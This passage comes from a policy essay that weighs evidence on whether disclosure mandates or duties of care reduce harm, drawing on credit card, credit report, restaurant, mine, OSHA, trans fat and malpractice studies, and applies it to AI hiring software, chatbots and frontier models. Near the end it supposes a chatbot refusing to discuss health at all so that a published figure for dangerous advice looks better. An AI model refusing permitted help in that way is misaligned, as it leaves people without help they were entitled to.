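The actual saving could also exceed the $57 million estimate, which holds each balance constant and so leaves out the savings that build up when someone pays extra every month. If everyone who switched had gone from paying nothing to paying the suggested amount for a whole year, the saving in that year would have been about $370 million, six and a half times the estimate but still only 3 percent of the saving from the fee limits.

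A better disclosure might have had a larger effect. Many banks put the new figures only on the monthly statement, which people who bank online rarely open. The message itself may also have been a problem. *Study finds minimum payment warnings nudge credit card payments up and down* (2014) describes an experiment by a marketing researcher at Boston College in which a warning about the cost of minimum payments had little effect. The three-year figure led some people to pay more and others to pay less. Someone who had planned to pay $200 could easily read a suggestion of $110 as permission to pay less.

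Even a much larger change in payments may not reduce debt. *The semblance of success in nudging consumers* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that made it harder for new cardholders to set up an automatic payment of exactly the minimum. After six months, the share of people paying exactly the minimum was 23 percent lower, but debt had not fallen significantly. Many had chosen an automatic payment only slightly above the minimum. Others had not set up automatic payments at all, which led to more missed payments. The intervention was not a disclosure, but it shows why a study should measure debt as well as payments.

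The fee limits included a rule that resembles a disclosure, under which a bank could charge over-limit fees only if it asked the customer and she agreed. Over-limit fees account for about three fifths of the estimated saving, but the reduction in late fees alone saved a little over $4 billion a year, about 75 times as much as the disclosure.

Unlike an ordinary notice, this opt-in protected people who ignored it. A customer who threw away the bank's letter about over-limit fees paid no such fees, whereas one who threw away her statement with the repayment figures kept paying interest as before. An opt-in can fail if a company gets people to consent with a click they don't think about, as happened when people promised NameDrop their first-born child. Banks evidently did not get many customers to consent this way, since over-limit fees almost disappeared.

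Banks might also have recovered the lost fees by raising interest rates, but Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of it. Their best estimate of the recovery from borrowers with low credit scores was about zero, and their margin of error rules out a recovery of more than 61 percent. Even if banks had recovered 61 percent from all borrowers, the fee limits would still have saved about 80 times as much as the disclosure. The size of the saving is less certain than these figures suggest. An earlier draft of the study put it at $20.8 billion, according to NBER's *New Evidence on the Effects of Credit Card Regulations* (2014).

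The study's estimates also stop in December 2011. According to *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025), a report to Congress from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), average interest rates on general-purpose cards, measured as a margin over the benchmark rate, rose by more than three percentage points between 2015 and 2024. This is about twice the fee limits' saving of 1.6 percent of balances, so if banks used even part of the increase to replace lost fees, the long-run saving was much smaller. The CFPB does not attribute the increase to any particular cause, and a trade association for banks attributes it partly to more lending to risky borrowers.

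About 15 percent of people with general-purpose credit cards made only the minimum payment in 2024, the highest share since at least 2015. By then, every statement had included repayment figures for more than a decade. The share might have been higher without these figures, but they can't have done much to change the habit.

The CARD Act also restricted increases in interest rates. Nelson (2025), in *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, reports that about half of all borrowing accounts had a rate increase of the restricted kind each year before the act, and almost none did afterward. Using a model of the market, he estimates that borrowers as a group were better off at every level of credit score. But banks could no longer raise the rates of customers who turned out to be risky, so they charged some safer customers more from the start. This raised the price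 of credit above what over 30 percent of the safest subprime borrowers were willing to pay, which a disclosure requirement would not have done.

The CARD Act is strong evidence that a rule about conduct can achieve far more than a disclosure. It is weaker evidence for a duty of care, because a bank knows exactly what a $25 limit allows it to charge, and a regulator can check compliance by looking at a statement. The Act's "reasonable and proportional" standard might have achieved much less if each bank had been free to decide what it meant.

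### Credit reports and the right to correct them

The combination of notice, explanation and correction in Colorado's 2026 AI act closely resembles what federal law has long required for credit reports. A lender or employer that rejects someone because of information in a credit report must send that person a notice. According to FTC testimony to the Senate, the notice must explain that the person can get a free copy of the report from the agency that supplied it and dispute anything inaccurate.

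Congress ordered the FTC to study the accuracy of credit reports. In the resulting 2012 study, a study associate helped 1,001 people review their reports and identify mistakes. The participants then disputed the mistakes through the normal legal process, and the researchers compared the new reports and scores with the originals, according to the FTC.

According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*, 262 of the study's 1,001 participants reported at least one error that could affect their credit score. Credit reporting agencies changed the reports of 206 of them, and the scores of 129 changed. According to the FTC, about 20 percent of the people who identified errors moved into a better risk category, which made them more likely to get a cheaper car loan. That is about 50 people, or one participant in 20.

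These results support a right to correction. Almost four in five people who reported an error got a change, and a corrected credit report can help with every later application. But the participants had a trained helper and were encouraged to file disputes. Someone who receives a rejection letter at home has to read it, order the report, spot the error and file the dispute on her own, and the study did not measure how many people would complete those steps.

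All the participants already had the right to correct their reports before the study began, but about one in five still had an error that an agency agreed to change once someone disputed it. Federal law also imposes a duty of care on credit reporting agencies, which must follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy. That duty had not prevented these errors either, so the fault does not lie only with disclosure.

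In a follow-up, the FTC contacted 121 participants who had at least one unresolved dispute. Most of them believed that at least one disputed item was still wrong, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group. Only 56 of the people who reported errors had received no change, so many of the 121 must have had one item changed and another left alone. Some of the agencies' refusals may have been right, since consumers can be mistaken about what is an error.

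The think tank PERC (2017) accepts that many credit reports contain errors but argues that few contain one with a large effect on the score. In its own study, 0.5 percent of participants saw a change large enough to move them between broad classes of borrower, such as non-prime and subprime. Adjusting for differences from the FTC's method raises this to a little over 1 percent. One percent of all Americans with a credit report would still be a large number of people, but these figures mean that most corrections change little.

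Credit reports suit a correction right unusually well because they contain specific facts, such as a missed payment, that a person can recognize as false. The accountant in Denver had no false fact to correct. A correction right is therefore likely to help fewer people with AI decisions than with credit reports, unless it also covers how software uses correct data.

### Letters about stolen data

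Every US state requires organizations to tell people when a security failure may have exposed their personal data. These laws can reduce identity theft by prompting people to close accounts or watch for fraud. Companies may also improve their security beforehand because they fear losing customers or being sued if they have to disclose a breach.

States passed data breach disclosure laws at different times, so researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states with and without them. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) made this comparison using complaints to the FTC. They estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

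Their earlier results looked weaker. The security expert Bruce Schneier reports in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that the researchers first found that the laws reduced identity theft by only 2 percent. A 2008 draft found "no statistically significant effect," according to the blog post *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008). The figures of 2 and 6.1 percent may be closer than they look, because company breaches cause up to 35 percent of known identity thefts, and 6.1 percent of that is about 2 percent of all identity theft.

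A 2 percent reduction in identity theft could still be worthwhile. Identity theft cost American companies and consumers $56 billion in 2005, so if losses fell in proportion, the laws would save over $1 billion a year. The true effect may also be larger than estimated. The data are based on complaints, and breach letters may prompt people to notice and report thefts they would otherwise have missed, which would make the laws look less effective.

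Later work casts doubt on the idea that companies improve their security because they fear losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied Home Depot, an American home improvement chain from which criminals stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. They compared debit card sales over 20 weeks at 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, with sales at 114 stores farther away. All 302 stores belonged to the same company, so none could serve as an ordinary comparison group. But angry customers could easily go elsewhere only in the first group, so sales there should have fallen further after the news came out.

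Hydari and colleagues found no such difference and concluded that disclosure laws may be ineffective. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Their sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 16 percent, but their more precise estimate for store visits rules out a fall of more than about 5 percent. They also cite an earlier study in which another retailer's customers spent less after a breach, though the effect faded. Customers are only one source of pressure on a company. When Home Depot warned investors about the breach, it mentioned the costs of liability, lawsuits and repairs but not lost sales.

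If companies improve their security because they fear lawsuits, breach letters are a good example of disclosure supporting a duty of care, since customers who never hear about a breach can't sue over it. But customers can sue over careless security only if the law holds the company responsible for it, so this threat would disappear if breach letters replaced that responsibility.

The 6.1 percent estimate averages across laws with different requirements. According to research described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, some laws require reports to regulators or credit agencies as well as letters to consumers. The laws also differ in whether individuals can sue and in how likely harm must be before a company has to tell anyone. The estimate therefore includes the effects of regulator reports and enforcement powers, and may overstate what the letters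 achieved alone.

### Calories on menus

Calorie labels give diners one simple number at the moment of choice, and diners can order something else. A notice about an AI decision lacks these advantages. If disclosure has large effects anywhere, calorie labels should have them.

*Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) is a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. Across 25 studies, labels reduced the calories people selected by an average of 1.8 percent, according to Cochrane's *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption*. That is 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal, or about two almonds, according to Healthcare Management's *Calorie labelling leads to 'modest reductions' in food selection and consumption*.

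Clarke and colleagues think such a small reduction could still matter for public health if labels were widespread. This is plausible, because people eat several times a day and a label costs little. But according to Cochrane, the review only covers studies up to August 2021, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025) noted that it misses a number of recent ones. The same expert said that labels should accompany policies on prices and portion sizes. Smaller portions cut the calories in a meal even for people who never look at the label.

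### What separates large effects from small ones

The estimates are in different units, so their sizes are not directly comparable, but they show a clear pattern in who had to act.

| Measure | Estimated effect | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card fee limits | Fees of borrowers with low scores down by 5.3 points, from 14.7% of balances | The bank |
| Credit card repayment figures | Accounts paying the suggested amount up by 0.4 points, from 5.3% | The cardholder |
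| Credit-report disputes, with help | Reports changed for 21% of participants | The consumer, a helper and the agency |
| Data-breach letters | Identity theft from breaches down by 6.1% | The recipient, or a company that feared having to send such letters |
| Calorie labels | Calories selected down by 1.8% | The diner |

The fee limits cut fees by about a third for borrowers with low scores, without requiring them to change their behavior. These borrowers did not pay on time more often, and banks still approved many purchases that took them over their limits, but charged them less. The disclosures could work only by changing what people did, and their measured effects were mostly a few percent or less. The credit-report study reported a larger figure, but it measured what people could achieve with personal help, which notices do not provide.

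These results also suggest that the worked example's estimate that a notice would protect 20 of the 500 wrongly rejected applicants was realistic. A notice about AI would protect 9 of them if it worked as well as calorie labels, and about 30 if it worked as well as breach letters. Like the comparison with payday envelopes, both of these probably overstate the benefit, because a rejected applicant can't fix the problem alone.

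The worked example's figures for the duty of care get less support. The assumption was that employers who complied would cut wrongful rejections by 40 percent, and the fee limits did reduce fees by a similar proportion for borrowers with low scores. But banks could comply by changing a number in their billing systems. An employer would have to find out whether its software was unfair, work out why, and fix it without creating a new problem. A regulator would also find it much harder to check whether the employer had tried hard enough.

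## Studies of disclosures that change what companies do

Repayment figures and calorie labels depend on readers to act on them. The strongest case for transparency mandates comes from disclosures that work even if few customers read them, because companies change their conduct to avoid looking bad. After American water utilities had to tell customers about contaminants, the large ones cut their violations by 30 to 44 percent, although customers could do little to get their water elsewhere. This example comes from the same essay in The Regulatory Review that described falling death rates at poorly rated dialysis centers.

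### Restaurant grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show viewers dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their latest hygiene inspection result in the window. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. For lower scores, the card showed the number. The county had already been inspecting restaurants for years, so the cards changed only what diners could see.

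*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) is the classic study of Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grade cards. It estimates that compulsory cards raised inspection scores by 5.3 percent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene did. Afterward, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent relative to the rest of California.

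The fall in hospital admissions mattered most because hygiene rules exist to prevent illness, and scores could have risen only because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade cost the owner money. Jin and Leslie relied on it to show that kitchens had become cleaner. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted grades, and the hospital figure came up in 61 percent of the debates that subsequent researchers identified.

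*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) gives a different explanation for the fall. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, apparently caused by contamination at a single large egg ranch, had hit the south of the state and peaked around 1994. Jin and Leslie's hospital data started in 1995, so they covered the end of the outbreak but not its beginning. Their comparison group was the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had not reached. In 1998, the salmonella rate fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles and by 41 percent in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

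Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other southern counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998, which none had, and found the same "effect" there. When they compared Los Angeles with those counties instead of the whole state, the effect of the grades disappeared. Their margin of error does not rule out a modest benefit, a reduction of up to about 18 percent.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline is still pronounced when compared with central and northern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles grades may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. The timing is evidence against this suggestion, because illness in those counties had been falling for about three years before restaurants posted the first grade cards. Ho and colleagues also tested for such spillovers and found none.

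They did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so there is still good evidence that diners cared about the grades and that scores went up. But without the hospital figure, it is harder to tell whether scores rose because kitchens got cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient. According to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group on disclosure policy, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 percent at the start to 83 percent by 2003, which fits either explanation. Ho's earlier *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, gives some reason to suspect the inspectors. It concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the grades there to be reliable.

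### Mine safety in financial reports

Mine safety disclosures make it possible to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of new information. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration already published mines' safety records on its website when the Dodd-Frank financial reform act of 2010 required some mine owners to repeat those records in their financial reports. The requirement applied to owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) requires them to disclose violations, penalties, legal actions and deaths. A company must also file a separate notice when it receives an order about an imminent danger.

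A 2017 difference-in-differences study by Hans Christensen and three co-authors compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners do not. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the safety disclosures that Dodd-Frank required reduced safety citations by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent. The law professor Woody specifies in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the first figure is for citations per hour of inspection, so fewer inspections would not explain the decline. Productivity fell by 0.9 percent, which suggests that the mines spent time on safety and not just on paperwork.

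The pressure seems to have come from investors. When a company reported an imminent danger order to the SEC, mutual funds cut their holdings by more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the mine regulator's website. Share prices also typically fell by 1.4 percentage points more after a citation. The information was public in both cases, but investors read SEC filings and may not have known about the website.

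Mine owners were also under pressure to improve safety after an explosion killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010, three months before Dodd-Frank became law. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* finds that accident rates at mines in the same state fall by 18 to 80 percent in the second year after a disaster. Christensen's comparison removes this influence only if both groups of mines reacted equally to the explosion. The mine's owner was a listed company, so other listed companies may have reacted more strongly. Investors' response suggests that the filings had some effect of their own, but the 13 percent could include some of the disaster's effect.

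### Press releases about workplace violations

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces safety rules in most American workplaces. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1 percent of the 8 million workplaces they covered in 2016. In 2009, under a policy its director called "regulation by shaming," OSHA told its regional offices to send local newspapers and trade publications a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions.

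Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. An employer with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was far more likely to publicize the larger penalty. OSHA had not disclosed the cutoff, so employers could not aim to stay below it. Johnson examined what happened at other workplaces nearby, whose managers might have read the news and worried about being next.

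In his 2017 draft, Johnson looked at later inspections of workplaces in the same industry as a penalized employer and within five kilometers of it. Inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per workplace when that employer's penalty was just above the cutoff for a press release than when it was just below. But regional offices often ignored the rule, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations per workplace for each actual press release, a 73 percent reduction from the comparison group's average of 2.4. The improvement lasted for the three years Johnson followed, and he found none in other industries. He also found no effect when he repeated the test with cutoffs that OSHA had never used.

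OSHA's press releases compare well with its inspections. *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) cites research finding that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by up to 48 percent. By that measure, one press release improved compliance at neighboring workplaces about 50 percent more than inspecting every one of them would have. The published version estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match one press release. The draft estimated at least 40, so the number depends heavily on assumptions, but even at 40, press releases would be a much more efficient way to improve compliance.

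The evidence on injuries is weaker. In the draft, areas around employers just above the cutoff had 47 percent fewer inspections prompted by a death or very serious accident. Adjusting that figure for the 26-point difference in the same way would mean that each press release prevented more accidents than would have happened without it, which is impossible. Press releases may reduce serious accidents, but chance has probably inflated the estimate.

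Compliance improved only in areas with strong unions, though it improved there even at workplaces without a union. Johnson suggests that workers with bargaining power can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions. Violations unrelated to the hazards described in the press release fell at least as much as those related to them, which is evidence against another explanation he considered, that managers had simply learned what OSHA was looking for.

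### Trans fat labels and the bans that followed

The restaurants, mines and workplaces all had to follow safety rules. Trans fat was legal, so its label is a better test of what disclosure can do without a rule about conduct. Trans fat raises the risk of heart disease, and food companies produced most of it by partially hydrogenating vegetable oil, which made products last longer. From January 2006, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required companies to list the amount of trans fat on nutrition labels.

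Many manufacturers changed their recipes, some before the trans fat labeling deadline, which protected even shoppers who never looked at a label. The FDA estimated that Americans' average intake of trans fat from partially hydrogenated oils fell from 4.6 grams a day in 2003 to about 1 gram in 2012. The labels were not the only cause. New York City voted in 2006 to restrict trans fat in restaurants, other places followed, and manufacturers faced lawsuits and bad press. But the 78 percent fall is far larger than anything calorie labels achieved, and the trans fat labels probably contributed substantially.

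The remaining gram was harder to remove. Restaurant meals had no nutrition label. Packaged food with less than half a gram per serving could list zero, so a person who had five servings with 0.4 grams each ate 2 grams from food labeled as having none. Some makers of products such as frosting and microwave popcorn kept using partially hydrogenated oils. In 2013 the FDA cited an estimate that further reductions could prevent 7,000 deaths from heart disease a year. In 2015 it decided that the oils were no longer recognized as safe, and gave companies until June 2018 to stop most uses.

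Denmark set a legal limit in 2003 and all but eliminated industrial trans fat without relying on labels. Compared with that limit, the American label achieved most of the benefit of a ban, but more slowly, and a rule was needed for the rest. The label is still the best example among the older disclosure laws of disclosure preparing for a duty, because it probably made the rule easier to pass. By 2015 most companies had shown that they could manage without partially hydrogenated oils, so a ban imposed little extra cost on them.

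### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

A company or professional under pressure to improve a published figure will look for the easiest way to do it, which may not be the way the legislature intended. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients by hospital and surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared heart patients on Medicare in those states with similar patients elsewhere.

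The report cards improved the matching of patients with hospitals. According to a University of Bristol summary of the study by Dranove and colleagues, they also led hospitals to perform fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and to give them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. Overall, the states spent more on care and patients did worse, particularly the sickest. The study concludes that the report cards harmed patients and society "at least in the short run."

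A surgeon's published death rate can improve while more people die. In an invented example, a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2 percent die, and 10 very sick ones, of whom 20 percent die. Her published rate is 3.8 percent. If she turns the very sick patients away, her rate falls to 2 percent, but 30 percent of those patients die without the operation, so expected deaths among the same 100 people rise from 3.8 to 4.8. Both states adjusted the published rates for how sick the patients were, but this corrects only for risks that the records capture, and a surgeon who examines a patient usually knows more than that.

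Leslie saw the same danger in extending restaurant grades to health insurers, warning that insurers might change their behavior to get the best grade even if the criteria were wrong (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). Restaurants are less able to do this because they can't easily choose which kitchen the inspector sees.

### How exposure changes conduct

In the cases where companies improved, someone measured a specific problem, and the result was simple enough for outsiders to use. Those outsiders could make the company lose money, customers or workers. Fixing the problem would also cost the company less than the bad publicity.

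| Case | Who produced the figure | Who could hurt the company | How it could improve the figure | Rule already in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | County inspectors | Diners | Clean the kitchen | Hygiene code |
| Mine records | Federal inspectors | Investors | Work more safely, at some cost in output | Mine-safety law |
| OSHA press releases | Federal inspectors | Workers, where unions were strong | Fix hazards such as missing guardrails | Workplace-safety law |
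| Trans fat labels | The manufacturer | Shoppers and the press | Use another oil | None on the amount of trans fat |
| Surgeon report cards | The state, from hospital records | Patients and the doctors who referred them | Operate better, or avoid the sickest patients | None on death rates |

Johnson's result for unions shows that disclosure doesn't bring improvement when its audience has no power. Areas with weak unions had the same inspectors, rules and press releases as other areas, but nothing improved there. The mine study shows that the audience also has to come across the information. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of restaurants with the review site Yelp in San Francisco, supports this. It found that showing hygiene scores on the site reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent. A prominent alert for the worst restaurants reduced those intentions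 by another 9 percent, and restaurants with an alert became less likely to get a second one.

The last column of the table matters most for deciding whether disclosure can replace a duty of care. Restaurant grades, mine records, OSHA press releases and water utilities' disclosures publicized violations of safety rules. Each law required safe conduct, and inspectors who could impose penalties checked compliance. Los Angeles, for example, could close a restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row. The publicity added to the consequences of breaking a rule, so these studies measure how much disclosure adds to a duty. None measured what would happen if a government abolished the rule and kept the publicity.

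Disclosure would probably have much less effect without an underlying rule. The public can use the rule to judge what counts as bad, so a newspaper can report that a factory broke the law without explaining how high a guardrail should be. Inspections to enforce the rule also produce the information that is disclosed. Only about 1 percent of OSHA's inspections led to penalties above the cutoff, so OSHA conducted about 100 inspections for each potential press release. The Los Angeles grades required about 75,000 inspections in 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. A legislature that adopted disclosure to save money on enforcement would lose most of what made these disclosures work.

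Trans fat is the main evidence that disclosure can change what companies do without a rule requiring the change. Toxic pollution may be another case. The Regulatory Review essay reports that after a 1986 law required companies to report their toxic pollution, some large companies committed, before the first reports came out, to cutting it by as much as 90 percent. Much of that pollution was legal. But the companies may not have made the promised cuts, and they estimated their own emissions, so this example is less certain than trans fat.

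In the worked example of 500 wrongly rejected job applicants, exposure would protect 65 people if it reduced wrongful rejections by 13 percent, as the new filings did for mine injuries. A notice alone protected 20, and a duty that half of the employers obeyed protected 100. A 73 percent reduction, like the one around OSHA's press releases, would protect 365. The estimates of 65 and 365 are for a system with an inspector and an enforceable standard, which a pure transparency mandate would not provide.

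### Why some disclosure policies last

Disclosure protects people only while it continues. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil ask why some disclosure policies grow stronger over time and others decay. They argue that the companies that must disclose bear the costs and have good reason to lobby against the policies, while the benefits are spread over many people who barely notice them. A policy therefore tends to weaken after the scandal that produced it.

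They argue that disclosure policies last when organized groups use the information and defend it, and when some of the disclosing companies gain from better disclosure. A company with a good record, for example, may want its competitors to reveal theirs. Over time, such policies tend to cover more, become more accurate, and attract more users. Corporate financial reporting has lasted since the 1930s largely because investors depend on it and each major scandal has led to stricter rules.

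Restaurant grading was one of their leading examples of a disclosure that works, but their evidence came only from Los Angeles, as Ho and colleagues point out. The reanalysis weakens the claim that grading prevented illness, but it doesn't affect the political argument that the many restaurants with an A gain from keeping the cards, because an A brings in revenue.

OSHA's press releases had no such support, because the policy was an internal instruction that a new administration could drop. ENR's *OSHA's First Trump-Era Press Releases Omit Sting For Employers* reports that OSHA issued no press releases for the first five weeks of Donald Trump's presidency in 2017, and that the first one after that celebrated a safety partnership with a construction trade group. By February 2026 the agency was naming violators again, as OSHA's *News Releases* (2026) shows. But Sullivan and O'Brien's *Workplace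 Inspections by OSHA Dropped Over a Six-Month Period of 2025* (2026) reports that inspections fell by 20 percent over those six months compared with a year earlier. With fewer inspections, OSHA will find fewer violations to publicize.

### Which conditions AI systems meet

Hiring software could meet most of these conditions. An auditor with access to the data could calculate the gap in scores between older and younger applicants as a single number. Employers choose among vendors, so they can punish a vendor for a bad result. Discrimination law gives them a reason to care, much as safety law did for the mines. Some fixes are easy, such as setting the software to ignore the year of a degree, though others could require the vendor to rebuild the product.

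Colorado's 2026 act does not require anyone to calculate the gap, and no independent inspector checks it. If the state did require employers to publish the gap, it would have to watch for the tactic the surgeons used. An employer could improve its figure by advertising jobs where few older people would see them, because people who never apply are not counted as rejected.

Chatbots meet the conditions less well. Users can switch easily and companies fear bad press, so the audience has some power. But there is no agreed measure of how safe a chatbot is for a lonely teenager, and a crude one would encourage companies to game it. A company that had to publish how often its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice could lower the figure by refusing to discuss health at all, even with people who have nobody else to ask.

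For frontier models, the audience for disclosures is probably the strongest part, because investors, business customers, journalists and governments all watch the leading developers closely. The measurement is much weaker. Developers run many of the tests themselves, and no single score captures the risk that a model will help someone attack a power grid. Outside researchers score developers mainly on how much they disclose, not on how dangerous their models are. Fixing a problem may also be expensive, or the fix may be unknown. A food company could buy a different oil, but a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its best model may have to delay the release and lose customers to a competitor.

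Frontier developers also have few safety rules to break. California makes them publish *safety frameworks*, their plans for managing severe risks, but sets no safety standard for release. A journalist can therefore report that a developer broke its own promises, which may embarrass it. The prospect of such stories gives every developer a reason to promise less, because a developer that promised very little would have few promises to break.

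## Evidence on whether duties of care reduce harm

A developer can't escape a duty of care by promising little, because the law sets the standard. But a duty can fail to reduce harm if nobody detects breaches or if companies produce paperwork without making their products safer. Researchers have studied duties of care for decades, mostly in hospitals and workplaces, and the results are mixed.

### How a duty of care is meant to work

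*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) lists four things that a patient who sues a doctor for negligence must prove: the doctor had a duty to treat the patient with care, the doctor breached it by falling short of professional standards, the breach caused an injury, and a court can compensate that injury. A regulator often needs to prove only the breach. For example, an inspector can fine a factory for a missing guardrail before anyone falls.

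Courts judge a breach by what a reasonable person would have done. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula: a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that testing hiring software for an age gap and fixing any gap would cost an employer $40,000 and prevent an expected $100,000 in losses to applicants. Under Hand's formula, the employer would be negligent if it didn't test.

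Whether the employer tests the software depends on how much it expects to pay if it doesn't. Most people who lose a job because of unfair software never find out, so the employer may expect to pay for only a small part of the harm.

| Share of the harm that leads to a successful claim | Payment per dollar of proven harm | Expected cost of not testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $100,000 | Test |
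| 10% | $1 | $10,000 | Don't test |
| 10% | $5 | $50,000 | Test |
| 50% | $1 | $50,000 | Test |

When detection is weak, a legislature can improve it or compensate by raising penalties, though higher penalties help only up to the amount that companies can pay and courts are willing to impose.

Detection is poor even in medicine, where the victim knows that something went wrong. According to *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law*, injuries from medical care are common, but patients seldom file claims and few receive payment. Courts and insurers also accept many invalid claims, which further weakens the incentive to take care because careful doctors may have to pay too. Most doctors carry insurance against such claims, though a lawsuit still takes up their time, causes them stress and damages their reputation.

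AI makes two of the four elements harder to prove. Herbosch explains in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that the developer of a machine-learning system does not write its decision procedure. The system finds its own statistical patterns, so even its developer may be unable to predict or explain what it does. A developer can then argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the harm. The accountant in Denver would also struggle to show that she did not get the job because of the software and not because another applicant was stronger.

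### Doctors who face less liability

Many American states have capped what injured patients can recover for pain, suffering and other losses without a market price. A cap leaves the doctor's duty of care in place but lowers what a doctor may have to pay for breaching it. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable harm in hospitals rose after states adopted caps.

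Five states capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. Zabinski and Black compared the change in patient safety at hospitals in those states with the change in states that kept their existing rules. They used 22 safety measures because each kind of accident is too rare to reveal much alone. Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, reports from a 2020 draft that preventable adverse events rose by 16 percent and malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31 percent. Needleman was arguing for raising or removing California's cap.

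Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied active-duty American service members, who cannot sue over treatment at a military hospital but can sue over treatment at a civilian one. Their families can sue in either case, so Frakes and Gruber used the families' care to adjust for any other differences between military and civilian hospitals. They also followed patients who gained the right to sue when the closure of a nearby military hospital forced them to go elsewhere.

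NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of a study by Frakes and Gruber, reports that inpatient spending was about 5 percent lower for patients who could not sue, and diagnostic testing was 22 percent lower. The study found no evidence that these patients were more likely to die or to return to the hospital. On this evidence, the threat of lawsuits mainly led doctors to order tests that did patients little good.

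The two results conflict less than they seem to. A patient who gets an infection in the hospital and recovers may not appear in figures for deaths or readmissions. Zabinski and Black found no rise in deaths either, so liability may prevent some injuries without preventing many deaths. Still, removing liability is a much bigger change than capping it, and should do more damage if liability is what keeps doctors careful. The patients Frakes and Gruber studied were younger and healthier than most, and many of the doctors earned salaries, which removes a financial reason to order tests. Military doctors also answer to their superiors whether or not a patient can sue.

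Most other research is closer to Frakes and Gruber's result. Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed over 100 findings on laws that limit malpractice liability and concluded that caps generally reduced spending and did not make patients worse off. A hospital association funded their work. They acknowledge that a finding of no effect can also mean the study was too imprecise to detect one.

The health law scholar Michelle Mello and her colleagues reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no significant link between liability and better care. Needleman replies that in all but one of the studies of liability limits, the estimates pointed toward worse care when liability fell. Courtemanche and Garuccio list several findings of better care after such limits, so the pattern may be less uniform than Needleman suggests.

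Some of those improvements support the idea that liability makes people careful, because they came after states limited a rule that lets a patient collect the full damages from any one of several defendants. A doctor who can no longer count on the hospital to pay for his mistakes has more reason to avoid them. In research on childbirth, six results show better outcomes after such limits, three show no effect and none show harm. Colorado's 2026 act similarly divides fault between the software vendor and the employer.

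The standard itself may matter more than the size of the damages. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2014) estimate that liability plays at most a modest role in the quality of care. They suggest this is because courts usually judge doctors against what other doctors do, so a doctor who follows poor local habits faces little risk of liability. In a later version of the research, they found that care improved in low-quality areas when states held doctors to a higher standard. Similarly, an AI duty of care that only required common industry practice would change little at a typical company. It would mainly affect companies more careless than their competitors.

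### Random workplace inspections

Workplace inspections offer better evidence than most lawsuits because an agency can choose workplaces to inspect at random. Inspectors usually go where there have been accidents or complaints, so the workplaces they visit look dangerous even if the visits make them safer. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate.

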